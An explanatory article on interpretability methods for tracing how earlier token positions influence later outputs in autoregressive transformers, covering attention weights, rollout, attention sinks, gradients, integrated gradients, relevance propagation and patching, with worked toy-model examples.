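# Attributing influence across token positions in autoregressive transformers

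## How one position in a text can affect a later one

An autoregressive transformer is a neural network that produces text one token at a time, with each token depending on everything before it. Nearly all large language models are of this type. A token can be a short word, a fragment of a longer one, or a punctuation mark. At each step, the network assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, a sampling rule selects one, and that token is added to the text before the network runs again.

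Attribution across positions means identifying which earlier positions in a text caused a later token to be what it is. This is sometimes easy, as when a name from the first sentence reappears in the third. It is harder when the model may have made a choice before writing the text that leads up to it, such as the rhyme at the end of a couplet or the action that follows a page of reasoning.

### Inside a transformer

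A position is the place of one token in the text. The network turns the token there into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes it up through a stack of layers (GPT-3, a large model from 2020, has 96). Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the residual stream. Every layer reads from it and adds its own output back in, so at any height the vector is the original token's vector plus everything the layers below have added. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, write the step as

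z(t, l) = z(t, l−1) + a(t, l) + m(t, l)

where z(t, l) is the residual stream at position t after layer l, a is the output of the layer's attention part, and m is the output of its feed-forward part, a small network also known as an MLP. As Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) explain in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, the MLP processes information within a position, while attention moves it between positions. Without attention, no position would receive anything from any other.

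An attention layer consists of several heads that work side by side. At every position a head multiplies the residual stream by three learned matrices, which gives three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, the paper that introduced the transformer, combine them as

softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V

where Q, K and V stack the queries, keys and values of all positions and d is the length of a key. Take position 9. The head multiplies the query there with the key of each position, which yields one score per position, and divides the scores by √d to keep them from growing too large. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1. The head then takes the weighted sum of the value vectors and, after one more matrix, adds the result to the residual stream at position 9. So queries and keys settle where a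 head reads from, and values settle what it carries back.

A causal mask prevents later positions from influencing earlier ones. Before the softmax, the network sets the attention score of every position after the current one to minus infinity, which makes its weight zero. Position 9 can therefore attend only to positions 1 to 9, and a change at position 9 does not affect any state at positions 1 to 8.

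Information can also travel in stages. A head in layer 3 may copy information from position 2 to position 5, and a head in layer 7 may copy it from position 5 to position 9. Position 2 then affects position 9 even if no head at position 9 puts any weight on position 2. Elhage and colleagues point to a subtler case, in which the copied information enters the queries and keys of a later layer. It then changes which positions the later heads read from, and may also change what they copy.

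Layers add their outputs together, which suggests splitting the final vector into a share for each input token. Oh and Schuler (2023) give such a split in *Token-wise Decomposition of Autoregressive Language Model Hidden States for Analyzing Model Predictions*, and it is exact for virtually all current transformers. However, it describes only the run that took place, since a different input token would have changed the attention weights and therefore the shares.

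### The internal route and the written route

An earlier position can affect a later output by two routes. In the internal route just described, later positions attend to states computed at the earlier position. *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) starts from the known fact that transformers compute information at one step and use it at later ones. In the written route, the network converts its final vector into probabilities, the sampling rule picks a token, and that token becomes the input at the next position.

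The two routes differ considerably in how much information they can carry. *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (2025) puts a written token at about 15 bits and a state of 2,560 numbers at about 40,960 bits. The larger figure is the storage size of the state (16 bits per number), so it is an upper limit, not a measure of how much information a later position uses. *The Weight of Silence* (2026), on chess models that reason without words, states that if the final vector held several plausible next steps, only the chosen word survives when the model writes it. This is true of the final vector but not of the layers beneath, whose states stay available to later positions through attention.

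The internal route also has a limit, because it only runs upwards through the layers. Each layer takes its input from the layer below, so the output of layer 10 can affect later positions only from layer 11 upwards. The top layer has no layer above it, so no later position can attend to its output. A result computed only in the top layer can therefore reach later positions only through the written token.

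Suppose a researcher changes one word of a prompt and wants to know how this affects a word forty tokens into the answer. She can feed the network the same forty answer tokens in both runs. Any change in the later word's probability must then come through the network's internal states, possibly including those at the forty positions in between, which can differ even though their tokens are the same. Alternatively, she can let the model write freely in both runs. The texts may then diverge, so the difference she measures combines the internal effect with the effect of the changed text. It also includes sampling noise, so she needs many runs. Because the two experiments measure different things, a small effect with the text held fixed is not evidence that the changed word had little influence on what the model would have written.

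Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, measured the routes separately. They gave language models multiple-choice questions, with or without a hint such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours a certain answer, and had the models write out their reasoning first. Write p(prompt, reasoning) for the probability of the hinted answer. The two quantities are then

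- internal route: p(hinted prompt, original reasoning) − p(original prompt, original reasoning)
- written route: p(original prompt, hinted reasoning) − p(original prompt, original reasoning)

where "hinted reasoning" is the text the model wrote after seeing the hint. With the professor's hint, the written route had an effect distinguishable from zero in all three of the small models and on all three question sets, and the two effects were often of similar size. The balance shifted with the case. For Gemma-3-4b the internal route was clearly larger on two of the question sets, while for Llama-3-8B the written route was larger on two. A hint in the prompt's metadata that gave the answer away worked mostly by the internal route, and a subtle visual mark beside the right option mostly by the written one. *Making Reasoning Matter* (2024) had earlier used the same kind of split, with the reasoning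 text kept fixed or swapped.

Methods that attribute each output token directly to the prompt necessarily omit any influence that passes through tokens the model has already generated, as Walker and Ewetz (2025) show in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*. When they included this influence by following chains from token to token, measured faithfulness rose by up to 40% on average.

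### Total and direct effect

The total effect of a change at an earlier position is the change it causes in a later output by all routes combined. A direct effect is the part that travels by one specified route while the others stay fixed. Both ideas come from causal mediation analysis, a branch of statistics used to work out, for instance, how much of a drug's benefit comes from the drug itself and how much from the aspirin patients take for the headache it causes.

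Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) brought the method to language models in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*. In one example, after "The nurse said that", GPT-2 gives "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. Changing "nurse" to "man" makes the probabilities 31.5% and 2.4%, a ratio of 13.1. They define the total effect as the proportional change in the ratio, 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 92.6. To measure the effect that passes through a single neuron, they keep "nurse" in the text and set only that neuron to the value it takes for "man". To measure the effect that bypasses the neuron, they change "nurse" to "man" and hold the neuron at its value for "nurse".

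Those two parts need not add up to the total, because a transformer is not linear and routes can strengthen or block one another. In GPT-2 they roughly did, which Vig and colleagues call surprising, but this may not hold elsewhere.

The meaning of "direct effect" depends on what the researcher holds fixed, so a figure for one means little unless the reader knows which paths it covers. McGrath and colleagues use the term for a layer's effect on the output through the residual stream, bypassing all later layers. Zaman and Srivastava use it for every effect that does not pass through the written reasoning, which includes a vast number of internal paths.

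Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, prove that copying the states of all positions at one layer from a run on another input of the same length captures the total effect of swapping the input exactly, because everything that reaches the output has to pass through that layer. Copying the state of a single position may not capture the total effect. In their example, two movie reviews differ in an adjective and a verb, and copying either word's state alone at layer 2 moves the model's output about half as far as copying the whole layer.

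### Readable, effective, relied on

Suppose a researcher suspects that a state at position 5 holds the word a model will write at position 12. She might mean that the word is readable there, meaning that a small classifier can recover it from the state. She might mean that the state is effective, meaning that altering it changes what the model writes at position 12. Or she might mean that the model relies on the state, meaning that the state helps produce the word when nobody intervenes. People often infer each of these claims from the one before it, but either inference can be wrong.

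Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, show that information can be readable from a model's internal state without that state affecting the output. They trained a vision transformer, which takes in patches of an image as a language model takes in tokens, to count simple shapes. In the final layers, a classifier could read the count from a patch containing a shape with over 90% accuracy, yet replacing that patch's state did not change the answer. In the middle layers, the classifier was much less accurate, but replacing the state could flip the answer from 1 to 2. This is one small network on artificial pictures, so the result shows that the mismatch can happen but not how common it is. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports something similar in a language model. Deleting components that mattered only to the classifier flipped the output much less than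 deleting those that the classifier and the model shared. A future word may also be readable simply because the same information is useful for predicting the current token, as *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) notes.

Changing part of a state may affect the output even if the model does not normally rely on that part. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes how this can happen when a researcher copies only one direction of a state from another run. That direction may combine a disconnected direction, which differs between the runs but has no effect on later computation, with a dormant direction, which can affect the output but normally has the same value in both runs. Copying along the combined direction transfers the difference from the disconnected part to the dormant part, so the output changes through a pathway that the model was not using.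 Other researchers dispute this interpretation of the cases found so far.

Tanyel and Ayvaz add a reason for caution that does not depend on the dispute. In one small model, a direction trained to change the verdict on a movie review moved it three times as far as swapping the entire review. Changing part of the state can have a larger effect than changing all of it when the rest pushes the output in the opposite direction, and training that rewards a bigger change will favor such parts. The effect is real, but most of the excess comes from how the direction was trained.

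A model can rely on a state even when changing that state has only a small effect on the output. When McGrath and colleagues replaced the output of one attention layer in a 7-billion-parameter model, a later attention layer contributed more and made up for part of the loss. They interpreted this as self-repair. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) proposes instead that the components already oppose each other in the undisturbed model. Under either explanation, the change in the final output can understate what the replaced output normally contributes.

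Reliance is thus the hardest of the three claims to establish, and the most important for determining whether a model plans. The available tools are attention weights, gradients, activation replacement, attribution graphs, probes and text regeneration, but none of them is enough to establish reliance alone.

### A model small enough to work by hand

The internal route is easier to picture with numbers. Take a toy model with three positions, two layers and a single number at each position in place of a vector. The inputs are 4, 1 and 1. Each layer outputs half of a position's own value plus half of its attention-weighted mix of the values it can read, with these weights:

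| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, reading at position 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Layer 1, reading at position 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Layer 1, reading at position 3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Layer 2, reading at position 3 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 |

The causal mask produces the zeros in the first two rows. In layer 1, position 1 stays at 4. At position 2, the weighted average is 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 1 = 2.5, and the output is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 2.5 = 1.75. At position 3, the weighted average is 1.6 and the output is 1.3. In layer 2, the weighted average at position 3 is 0.1 × 4 + 0.7 × 1.75 + 0.2 × 1.3 = 1.885, and the output is 0.5 × 1.3 + 0.5 × 1.885 = 1.5925.

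Information from the 4 at position 1 can reach that output by three routes. It can move to position 3 in layer 1 and stay there through layer 2. It can move to position 2 in layer 1 and then to position 3 in layer 2. Or it can stay at position 1 through layer 1 and move to position 3 in layer 2. Three routes are easy to follow one by one, but between positions ten apart in a thirty-layer model, the same method counts more than 600 million, even with all the heads in a layer counted as one.

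The toy model has no feed-forward part. It also has no written route, because it generates no tokens. Its attention weights are fixed, so the output is a weighted sum of the inputs. A real model computes its attention weights from queries and keys, so changing the 4 to another number would also change how much each position attends to it.

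## Evidence from attention weights

A transformer computes attention weights every time it runs, so a researcher with access to the model can obtain them with very little extra work. At each position, an attention head forms a weighted sum over positions, and each weight is one position's share of that sum. *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020) describes drawing the weights as a map as the easiest and most popular way to interpret a model.

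Such a map can mislead even in the toy model. The output at position 3 depends mostly on the first input, but the layer 2 weights there are 0.10, 0.70 and 0.20, which suggests that it depends mostly on the second. One reason is that layer 1 mixes some of the first input into position 2 before layer 2 reads it. Another is that the weights leave out the size of the numbers being averaged, and the first input is four times as large as the others. In large models, heads also put much of their weight on tokens that contribute almost nothing, which does not happen in the toy model.

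A weight also does not identify the content that made a query and a key match, which is a question for attribution graphs.

### Rollout and flow

Abnar and Zuidema proposed two ways to trace attention back to the input. Both average the heads of a layer into one table of weights, W, and then allow for the residual stream, through which each position keeps its own earlier state. That state gets half the credit:

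A = 0.5W + 0.5I

where I is the identity matrix, the table in which every position draws only on itself. Attention rollout multiplies the tables of successive layers:

rollout(l) = A(l) × rollout(l−1)

The result sums the strengths of all paths from an output position back to an input, where a path's strength is the product of the weights along it. In the toy model, the first step turns the layer 2 weights at position 3 into 0.05, 0.35 and 0.60. After the same step, the layer 1 weights on the first input are 1, 0.25 and 0.10 at positions 1, 2 and 3. The rollout score of the first input is therefore 0.05 × 1 + 0.35 × 0.25 + 0.60 × 0.10, or about 0.20.

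Attention flow treats the same weights as the capacities of pipes. A path can carry no more than its narrowest pipe allows, and an input's score is the most the whole network can carry to it. For the first input, this is 0.05 + 0.25 + 0.10 = 0.40. Flow scores need not sum to 1 because each input's score is calculated separately.

| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw weight in layer 2 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
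| Rollout | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.48 |
| Flow | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| Actual share of the output | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.30 |

Multiplying each input by its unrounded rollout score and adding the results gives 0.1975 × 4 + 0.3225 × 1 + 0.48 × 1 = 1.5925, exactly the toy model's output. The two match because the toy model has fixed weights and each position's own state counts for exactly half. Neither condition necessarily holds in a real transformer, so the 0.5 in the formula is a guess.

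Abnar and Zuidema tested the methods on a small six-layer model that predicts whether a missing verb is singular or plural. They replaced each input token in turn with an "unknown" token, measured the effect on the answer, and compared the resulting ranking of tokens with each method's scores. In the last layer the rank correlation was 0.29 for raw attention, 0.71 for rollout and 0.70 for flow. Rollout and flow had almost no advantage over raw attention on a larger model that classifies the sentiment of sentences. For that model they compared the scores with gradients instead, and no method's correlation exceeded 0.14.

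Neither model had a causal mask, and Abnar and Zuidema warned that both methods would favor early tokens in a model with one. In rollout, this happens because position 1 can attend only to itself, so any credit that reaches it stays there, and more arrives with every layer. In a stack of thirty copies of the toy model's first layer, rollout from position 3 assigns more than 99% of the credit to position 1.

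Recent results for rollout on generative models are poor. Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, built paragraphs from a piece of a story followed by a science passage that answers a question. Their score rewards credit on the science passage and penalizes credit on the story. Rollout came last of ten methods on all four models, with negative scores throughout. Because the story always came first, the test penalizes the bias toward early tokens that Abnar and Zuidema had predicted. The ranking is more useful than the scores themselves, because the paper defines the score as a difference between shares of a total of 1, which cannot exceed 1, yet reports values as high as 5.10 for its own method.

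### The size and direction of what a head carries

Rollout gives the first input of the toy model a fifth of the credit, although it supplies half of the output. The missing factor is its size. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed to include it by measuring

‖α f(x)‖

where α is the attention weight, f(x) is the vector the head would add to the residual stream if it attended only to that position, and the bars denote a vector's length. In layer 2 of the toy model, this raises the share of position 1 from 0.10 to 0.21.

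The correction gave different results for BERT, an early transformer that reads text in both directions. BERT's heads put very large weights on the separator token that marks the end of a passage, but Kobayashi and colleagues found that the vectors multiplied by those weights were short. The larger the weight on a separator, the shorter its vector tended to be (a rank correlation of −0.69), so the short vectors largely offset the large weights. This relation was almost absent for ordinary tokens. Very common words also had short vectors, which reduced their contribution without changing their weights.

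Length is still not enough, since two long vectors that point in opposite directions cancel. Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, therefore add a third factor:

contribution = α × (‖v‖ / ‖o‖) × cos(o, v)

Here v is the vector from one position and o is the summed output of the attention layer. Their cosine ranges from 1 when they point the same way to −1 when they are opposed. Contributions sum to 1 over all heads and positions, and a contribution is negative when v points at least partly in the opposite direction to o.

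In Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, attention weights alone explained 5.5% of the variance in this measure. Excluding the first token raised the figure to 45%. Multiplying the weights by length raised it to 58%, and multiplying them by direction instead raised it to 83%. These percentages show how far raw attention weights depart from the new measure, but not whether the new measure is right. To test that, Cunningham and Muça Cirone ranked tokens by each method and set the vectors of the top-ranked ones to zero. Across four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, this worsened predictions most when tokens were ranked by contribution weights and least when they were ranked by raw attention. The test excluded the tokens that absorb attention, because removing them damages a model for other reasons.

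### Attention sinks

An attention head's weights must sum to 1, so the head must put weight on some position even when no earlier position is relevant. In almost all trained transformers, that weight goes to the first position, which usually holds a marker for the beginning of the text and is called an attention sink. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) cites a measurement by Qiu and colleagues on a model with 15 billion parameters, in which the first token received 46.7% of the attention on average and 83% in one layer. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) traces the choice of the first token to the causal mask, which lets every later position read the first one but prevents the first from reading any of them.

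The causal mask also limits what information this sink can carry, because the state at position 1 depends only on the token at that position. If that token is always the same marker, its state is the same for every prompt, and attention to it cannot carry any information about the prompt. An attention map that shows half of a model's attention on position 1 therefore reveals very little about where the next word came from.

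The sink still affects the output. When Xiao and colleagues dropped the first few tokens from the memory of a model generating a long text, its performance collapsed. Cunningham and Muça Cirone set only the sink's value vector to zero, in layers 2 to 30 of Llama-3.1-8B, and the model's predictions also got worse. They found that the value vectors of other tokens tend to point in a common direction, and that the sink's tends to point away from them. They hypothesize that many small weights on irrelevant tokens add up to an unwanted push in the common direction, and that the sink cancels it. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* mentions a related proposal by Barbero and colleagues that sinks keep the states of different positions from blending too quickly.

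*BOS Summary* (2026), on models that process images as well as text, cites work arguing that the sink encodes "structured, global information" that shapes the model's output. If the sink is a fixed marker at position 1, that information could concern text in general but not the specific prompt. A period, however, can carry information about the prompt because its position can attend to the sentence before it. Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *AttnTrace*, observed that attention to a passage concentrates on a few tokens such as periods, and they suspect that the model uses these tokens to collect information about the sentence. Deleting every heavily attended punctuation mark from an attention map may therefore remove part of the path by which the passage influenced the output.

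### Splitting the score of the next word

All these corrections describe what attention adds within a layer. They do not show whether the addition made a particular word more likely. Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions*, connected the two by splitting the logit, the score that a word receives before the final softmax turns scores into probabilities. The logit is the product of the last residual stream with a fixed vector u for the word. Since that stream is a sum, the logit is one too:

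logit = x₀·u + Σ m(l)·u + Σ a(l)·u

where x₀ is the token's original vector, and m(l) and a(l) are the outputs of the feed-forward and attention parts of layer l. Each attention output is itself a sum over positions, so every position has its own term.

The simpler version of the method credits each term to the token at its position. ALTI-Logit, the fuller version, also estimates how much of each state came from each input token. In one example, the states at positions 2 and 3 add 10 and 4 to the logit of "time". The word "upon" makes up half of the state at position 2 and a quarter of the state at position 3, so its contribution is 10 × ½ + 4 × ¼ = 6. To explain why a model wrote "has" instead of "have", one computes the scores for both words and takes the difference.

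Ferrando and colleagues compared the simpler version with raw attention on German-to-English translation, using 508 sentence pairs in which people had marked the corresponding words. The error rate was 48.6% for attention weights, 41.4% for vector lengths and 26.0% for logit contributions. In a larger multilingual model, the error rate was 96.4% for raw attention and 27.3% for the logit method. Agreement with human word matching is only indirect evidence about what a model relies on, but the raw weights seem unlikely to be a good guide in the multilingual model.

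Like Oh and Schuler's exact split, the method takes the attention weights as given and leaves the output of the feed-forward layers undivided. In *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) retested ALTI-Logit on verbs that must agree with their subjects. They found that the 2023 benchmark had sometimes marked the wrong subject, which made the method look worse than it was. Its score on the smallest GPT-2 rose from about 0.60 to 0.81, the best of the five methods tested, where 1 means that the subject always ranks first. On Llama-3.2-1B, however, ALTI-Logit scored 0.62, against 0.81 for a method that also assigns credit to queries and keys. In examples from that model, ALTI-Logit gave high importance to the beginning-of-text marker as well as to the subject. Arras and colleagues could not explain why the ranking changed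 between model families.

### Is attention explanation?

*Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) found that attention weights correlate poorly with gradients and other measures of importance, according to the summary in *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025). It also found that one can often change the weights without changing the output much. If two very different sets of weights give nearly the same output, it is hard to say that either set explains it.

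Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter replied the same year with *Attention is not not Explanation*. They argued that the parts of a model are trained together, so substituting other weights by hand reveals little about the ones it computes, and that an attention map can be one useful explanation without being the only possible one. Both papers dealt mainly with recurrent classifiers that had a single attention layer, a much simpler case than a language model with hundreds of heads.

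Jain and Wallace's conclusion holds up well for raw weights in generative models, where attention sinks and mixing between layers also support it. Cohen-Wang and colleagues note that averaging weights over all heads identifies the important parts of a prompt well in some models and very badly in others. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) likewise treats raw attention as a method that takes little compute but is not always faithful.

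Attention weights do contain information about influence. A large weight shows that a position could have passed information on, which makes attention useful for choosing what to test next. Researchers have used it to rank attention heads in work on rhyming couplets and to find "receiver heads", which concentrate on a few sentences of a reasoning trace. The weights don't show what information was passed on or whether the model relied on it.

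### Learning how much each head should count

If some heads are informative and others are not, one can try to learn which. Cohen-Wang and colleagues do this with a method called AT2. They divide the prompt into sources, which may be sentences or single tokens, and give each source the score

score(s) = Σ θ(h) × attention(h, s)

where attention(h, s) is the weight that head h puts on the source, averaged over the tokens of the sentence to be explained, and θ(h) is a learned coefficient for that head. Setting all the coefficients equal gives the plain average.

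To learn the coefficients, they took 2,000 examples and made 32 altered versions of each, blocking attention to each source with probability one half. They then adjusted the coefficients so that the summed scores of the remaining sources tracked the probability of the original sentence as closely as possible. Training takes about as much compute as running the model 64,000 times. Scoring a new text then takes less than half the time of a single run.

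In one example, Phi-3.5-mini, a small model from Microsoft, was given a football report and asked how long a kicker's shortest field goal was. It answered 21 yards and listed all three distances. The head with the highest coefficient attended to tokens that looked clearly relevant to the answer, while the plain average put its highest score on a seemingly arbitrary token.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested AT2 by removing the five highest-scoring sources and measuring how far the probability of the sentence fell, and by checking whether the scores predicted the effects of random removals. AT2 beat plain averaging and a gradient method on both measures for all three models. Its lead over plain averaging was especially large for Phi-3.5-mini. AT2 performed about as well as fitting a separate model to dozens or hundreds of ablations for each new text. Coefficients learned from a general collection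 of examples worked about as well as those learned from the specific task.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues also tested a practical use of AT2 on HotpotQA, a set of questions that each require two passages, which are mixed with irrelevant ones. They kept only the passages that AT2 scored highest and had the model answer again. Over 4,000 questions, the answers improved more than when the passages were selected using the plain average or 32 ablations per question. For this test, AT2 had learned its coefficients from other HotpotQA questions.

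AT2 scores well partly because it is trained to predict the effects of removing sources, and both of its evaluation measures are based on those same effects. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) finds that these two measures tend to favor methods based on leaving sources out. AT2 also keeps the sentence being explained fixed, so it estimates influence only through the internal route. Cohen-Wang and colleagues add that summing scores ignores interactions between sources, and that attention helps predict all the likely next words. If a model gives "cat" a probability of 0.5 and "dog" 0.4, its heads probably attend to evidence for both, whichever word it goes on to write.

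Interactions between sources matter most when the sources say the same thing. Wang and colleagues studied prompts in which an attacker has planted several texts, each sufficient to produce a false answer. Removing one has little effect because the others remain, and attention to each is weak because they share it. If m tokens have identical keys, none can receive more than 1/m of a head's weight. Their method, AttnTrace, scores many random subsets of the texts, which often separates the duplicates, and counts only the most attended tokens in each text. When texts were planted among HotpotQA passages, 95% of the texts AttnTrace picked out were planted, compared with 80% for an earlier method based on removal. AttnTrace took about 10 seconds per case, while the earlier method took more than 100. Wang and colleagues report that AT2 also performed worse than AttnTrace, and suggest that the important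 heads may differ between tasks.

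## Evidence from gradients

A gradient measures how fast an output changes as one of its inputs changes. To use it across positions, take the log-probability of a later token and differentiate it with respect to the residual stream at an earlier position s and layer l:

g(s, l) = ∂ log p(later token) / ∂z(s, l)

The result is a vector with one number for each coordinate of the state. If the third number is 0.2, raising the third coordinate by a tiny amount raises the log-probability by 0.2 times that amount.

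Unlike an attention weight, the gradient covers every internal path between the two positions, including paths through feed-forward layers and paths that change where a later head attends. It omits influence that passes through the choice of tokens in between, because those tokens are held fixed and choosing a token is a discrete step that can't be differentiated.

Computers find gradients by working backward from the output, one layer at a time. In the toy model, the output at position 3 responds to the three layer 1 states at rates of 0.05, 0.35 and 0.60. For each input, multiplying these rates by the rates at which the layer 1 states respond to that input, then adding the products, gives the same result as attention rollout because the toy model's attention weights are fixed. The gradients for the three inputs are therefore 0.1975, 0.3225 and 0.48.

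All three gradients reuse the same rates from the upper layer, so one backward pass scores every earlier position. Removing tokens one at a time from a thousand-token prompt would take a thousand extra runs. *Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) reports that, for one example on a small Llama model, the forward pass took 0.069 seconds and the backward pass took 0.027 seconds.

### Gradient times input

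A gradient is a rate per unit of input, and the toy model's first input has four units. The usual correction is to multiply the two:

score(s) = x(s) · g(s)

where x(s) is the vector of the input token at position s, g(s) is the gradient with respect to it, and the dot stands for multiplying matching coordinates and adding the results. In the toy model the scores are 0.79, 0.3225 and 0.48, which are exactly the three inputs' contributions to the output of 1.5925.

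The match is exact because the toy model is linear. Real networks have many nonlinearities, including the final softmax. The gradient of a token's log-probability with respect to its own logit is 1 − p, where p is the token's probability. If the model gives a token a probability of 0.99, that gradient is only 0.01, and the gradients at earlier positions tend to be small as well. Many methods therefore differentiate the logit instead.

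### Saturation

Suppose the toy model's output cannot exceed 1. The inputs 4, 1 and 1 would otherwise produce 1.5925, so the output is 1, and a small change to the first input does not affect it. The gradient and gradient times input at position 1 are therefore both zero, even though the output depends on the first input. Setting that input to 0 lowers the output to 0.8025, a drop of 0.1975. (The drop equals the earlier gradient by coincidence.)

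Integrated gradients deals with this by averaging the gradient along a straight line from a baseline input x′ to the actual input x:

IG(i) = (x(i) − x′(i)) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x(i) dα

Here f is the output, i is one coordinate of the input, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the actual input. In the toy model, the second and third inputs stay at 1 while the first rises from 0 to 4. The output rises at a rate of 0.1975 until the first input reaches 1, then stays flat for the remaining three quarters of the path. The average gradient is therefore a quarter of 0.1975, and multiplying it by 4 gives 0.1975, the true drop in output when the first input is returned to 0.

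That answer depends on the starting point:

| Baseline for the three inputs | Credit to the first input |
|---|---|
| 0, 1, 1 | 0.1975 |
| 0, 0, 0 | 0.496 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0 |

In the second row, all three inputs rise together and share credit for raising the output from 0 to 1. In the third row, the whole line lies in the flat region, so every gradient along it is zero. Pramanik and colleagues construct the same kind of failure with a ReLU, a common unit that outputs zero for any negative input. They add that smooth units can produce nearly the same result, because their gradients become tiny without reaching zero.

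### No natural "absent token"

Every row of that table is calculated correctly, so the choice of baseline needs a reason. For attribution across positions, the obvious baseline is the same text with the token missing, but an autoregressive model has no standard input for a missing token because its training text has a real token at every position. Neither a vector of zeros nor the average of all token vectors is the vector of any token. A padding token may have been rare or absent in training, or may have a meaning of its own. Deleting the token also moves every later token one position earlier.

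The line between the baseline and the input has the same problem, since the points along it are mixtures that don't correspond to any word. A 2021 variant by Soumya Sanyal and Xiang Ren adapts the path to discrete tokens but still needs a baseline.

Training can supply the missing baseline. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail et al., 2026) describes Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model trained to fill in masked tokens. Because masks were part of its training, replacing a token with a mask removes the information at that position without giving the model an unfamiliar input. This does not help with the many models trained without masks.

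### Passing credit backward

Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, also works backward from the output, but it hands down shares of credit where a gradient hands down rates of change. It starts with the logit of the later token. At each linear layer, it divides the credit R of every output among the inputs in proportion to what they contributed:

R(xᵢ) = Σⱼ (xᵢwᵢⱼ / yⱼ) × R(yⱼ)

where wᵢⱼ is the weight from input xᵢ to output yⱼ.

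Attention does not fit this rule, because it multiplies two things that both depend on the text: the attention weights and the values. AttnLRP, which Reduan Achtibat and colleagues introduced in 2024, splits the credit for each product equally between them. For a single coordinate of a head's output o = Σ aᵢvᵢ, the rule is

R(aᵢ) = R(vᵢ) = ½ × (aᵢvᵢ / o) × R(o)

A weight's credits are then summed over all coordinates and passed through the softmax to the raw attention score sᵢ:

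R(sᵢ) = sᵢ × (R(aᵢ) − aᵢ Σⱼ R(aⱼ))

From there, another equal split divides the credit between the query and the key.

In layer 2 of the toy model, the state at position 1 supplied 0.4 of the weighted average of 1.885. If the model computed its attention weights from queries and keys, AttnLRP would assign 0.2 to the state and 0.2 to its attention weight. The three weights together would receive 0.9425. Position 1 holds a tenth of the attention, so its proportional share would be 0.094. Its weight would receive more than that, making the bracket in the softmax rule positive. This step can credit a token for directing attention to the right place even if none of the token's own content reaches the output.

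Other parts of the network need their own rules. The post *R-lens* describes three that add almost no computation to an ordinary backward pass. The first treats the divisor in a normalization layer as a constant. The second treats a nonlinear activation function as multiplication by a fixed factor. The third splits credit equally between two branches that a feed-forward layer multiplies together.

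In the capped toy model, the fixed-factor rule replaces the cap with multiplication by 1/1.5925, so the first input receives 0.79/1.5925, or 0.496. LRP avoids the misleading zero, but its score is the input's share of the output and does not predict the effect of removing the input, which is a drop of 0.1975.

### Attribution patching

Activation patching replaces the state at one position and layer with the state from a run on another input, then measures the change in the output. Testing 500 positions in 32 layers this way takes 16,000 patched runs. Attribution patching estimates all of those results from one forward pass on each input and one backward pass:

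estimated effect = (z′ − z) · ∂m/∂z

where z is the original state, z′ is the state from the other run, and m is the measured output. It is a first-order estimate, meaning that it assumes the output keeps changing at its initial rate all the way from z to z′.

The comparison state comes from a real text, so the method does not need to represent an absent token. However, every result is relative to that text. A position scores zero if both inputs lead to the same state there, no matter how much the model uses it.

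In the original toy model, the estimate for replacing the 4 with 0 is −4 × 0.1975 = −0.79, which is exactly right. With the output capped at 1, the estimate for the same replacement is zero, while the estimate for replacing 0 with 4 is 4 × 0.1975 = +0.79. The true change is 0.1975 in size in both directions, so the first estimate misses the effect and the second is four times too large. Attribution patching is useful for choosing which positions to patch, but a low score does not rule a position out. Relevance patching, a variant that *R-lens* builds on, keeps the formula but replaces the raw gradient with LRP's coefficients.

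### Jacobian Scopes

The methods above explain the score of one token, but a model produces a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Liu and colleagues start from the Jacobian, the table of gradients of every coordinate of the final state y with respect to every coordinate of an input vector x(t). Computing the whole table would take one backward pass per coordinate of y. They choose a single direction v instead, which needs only one pass:

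influence(t) = ‖vᵀ ∂y/∂x(t)‖

This is the furthest that a change of fixed, small size at position t could move the final state along v. Three choices of v give three methods:

- Semantic Scope uses the output vector of a chosen word, so it measures influence on that word's logit.
- Fisher Scope uses the direction in which a small movement changes the whole probability distribution most.
- Temperature Scope uses the direction of the final state itself. Moving along it lengthens or shortens the state, which makes the distribution sharper or flatter.

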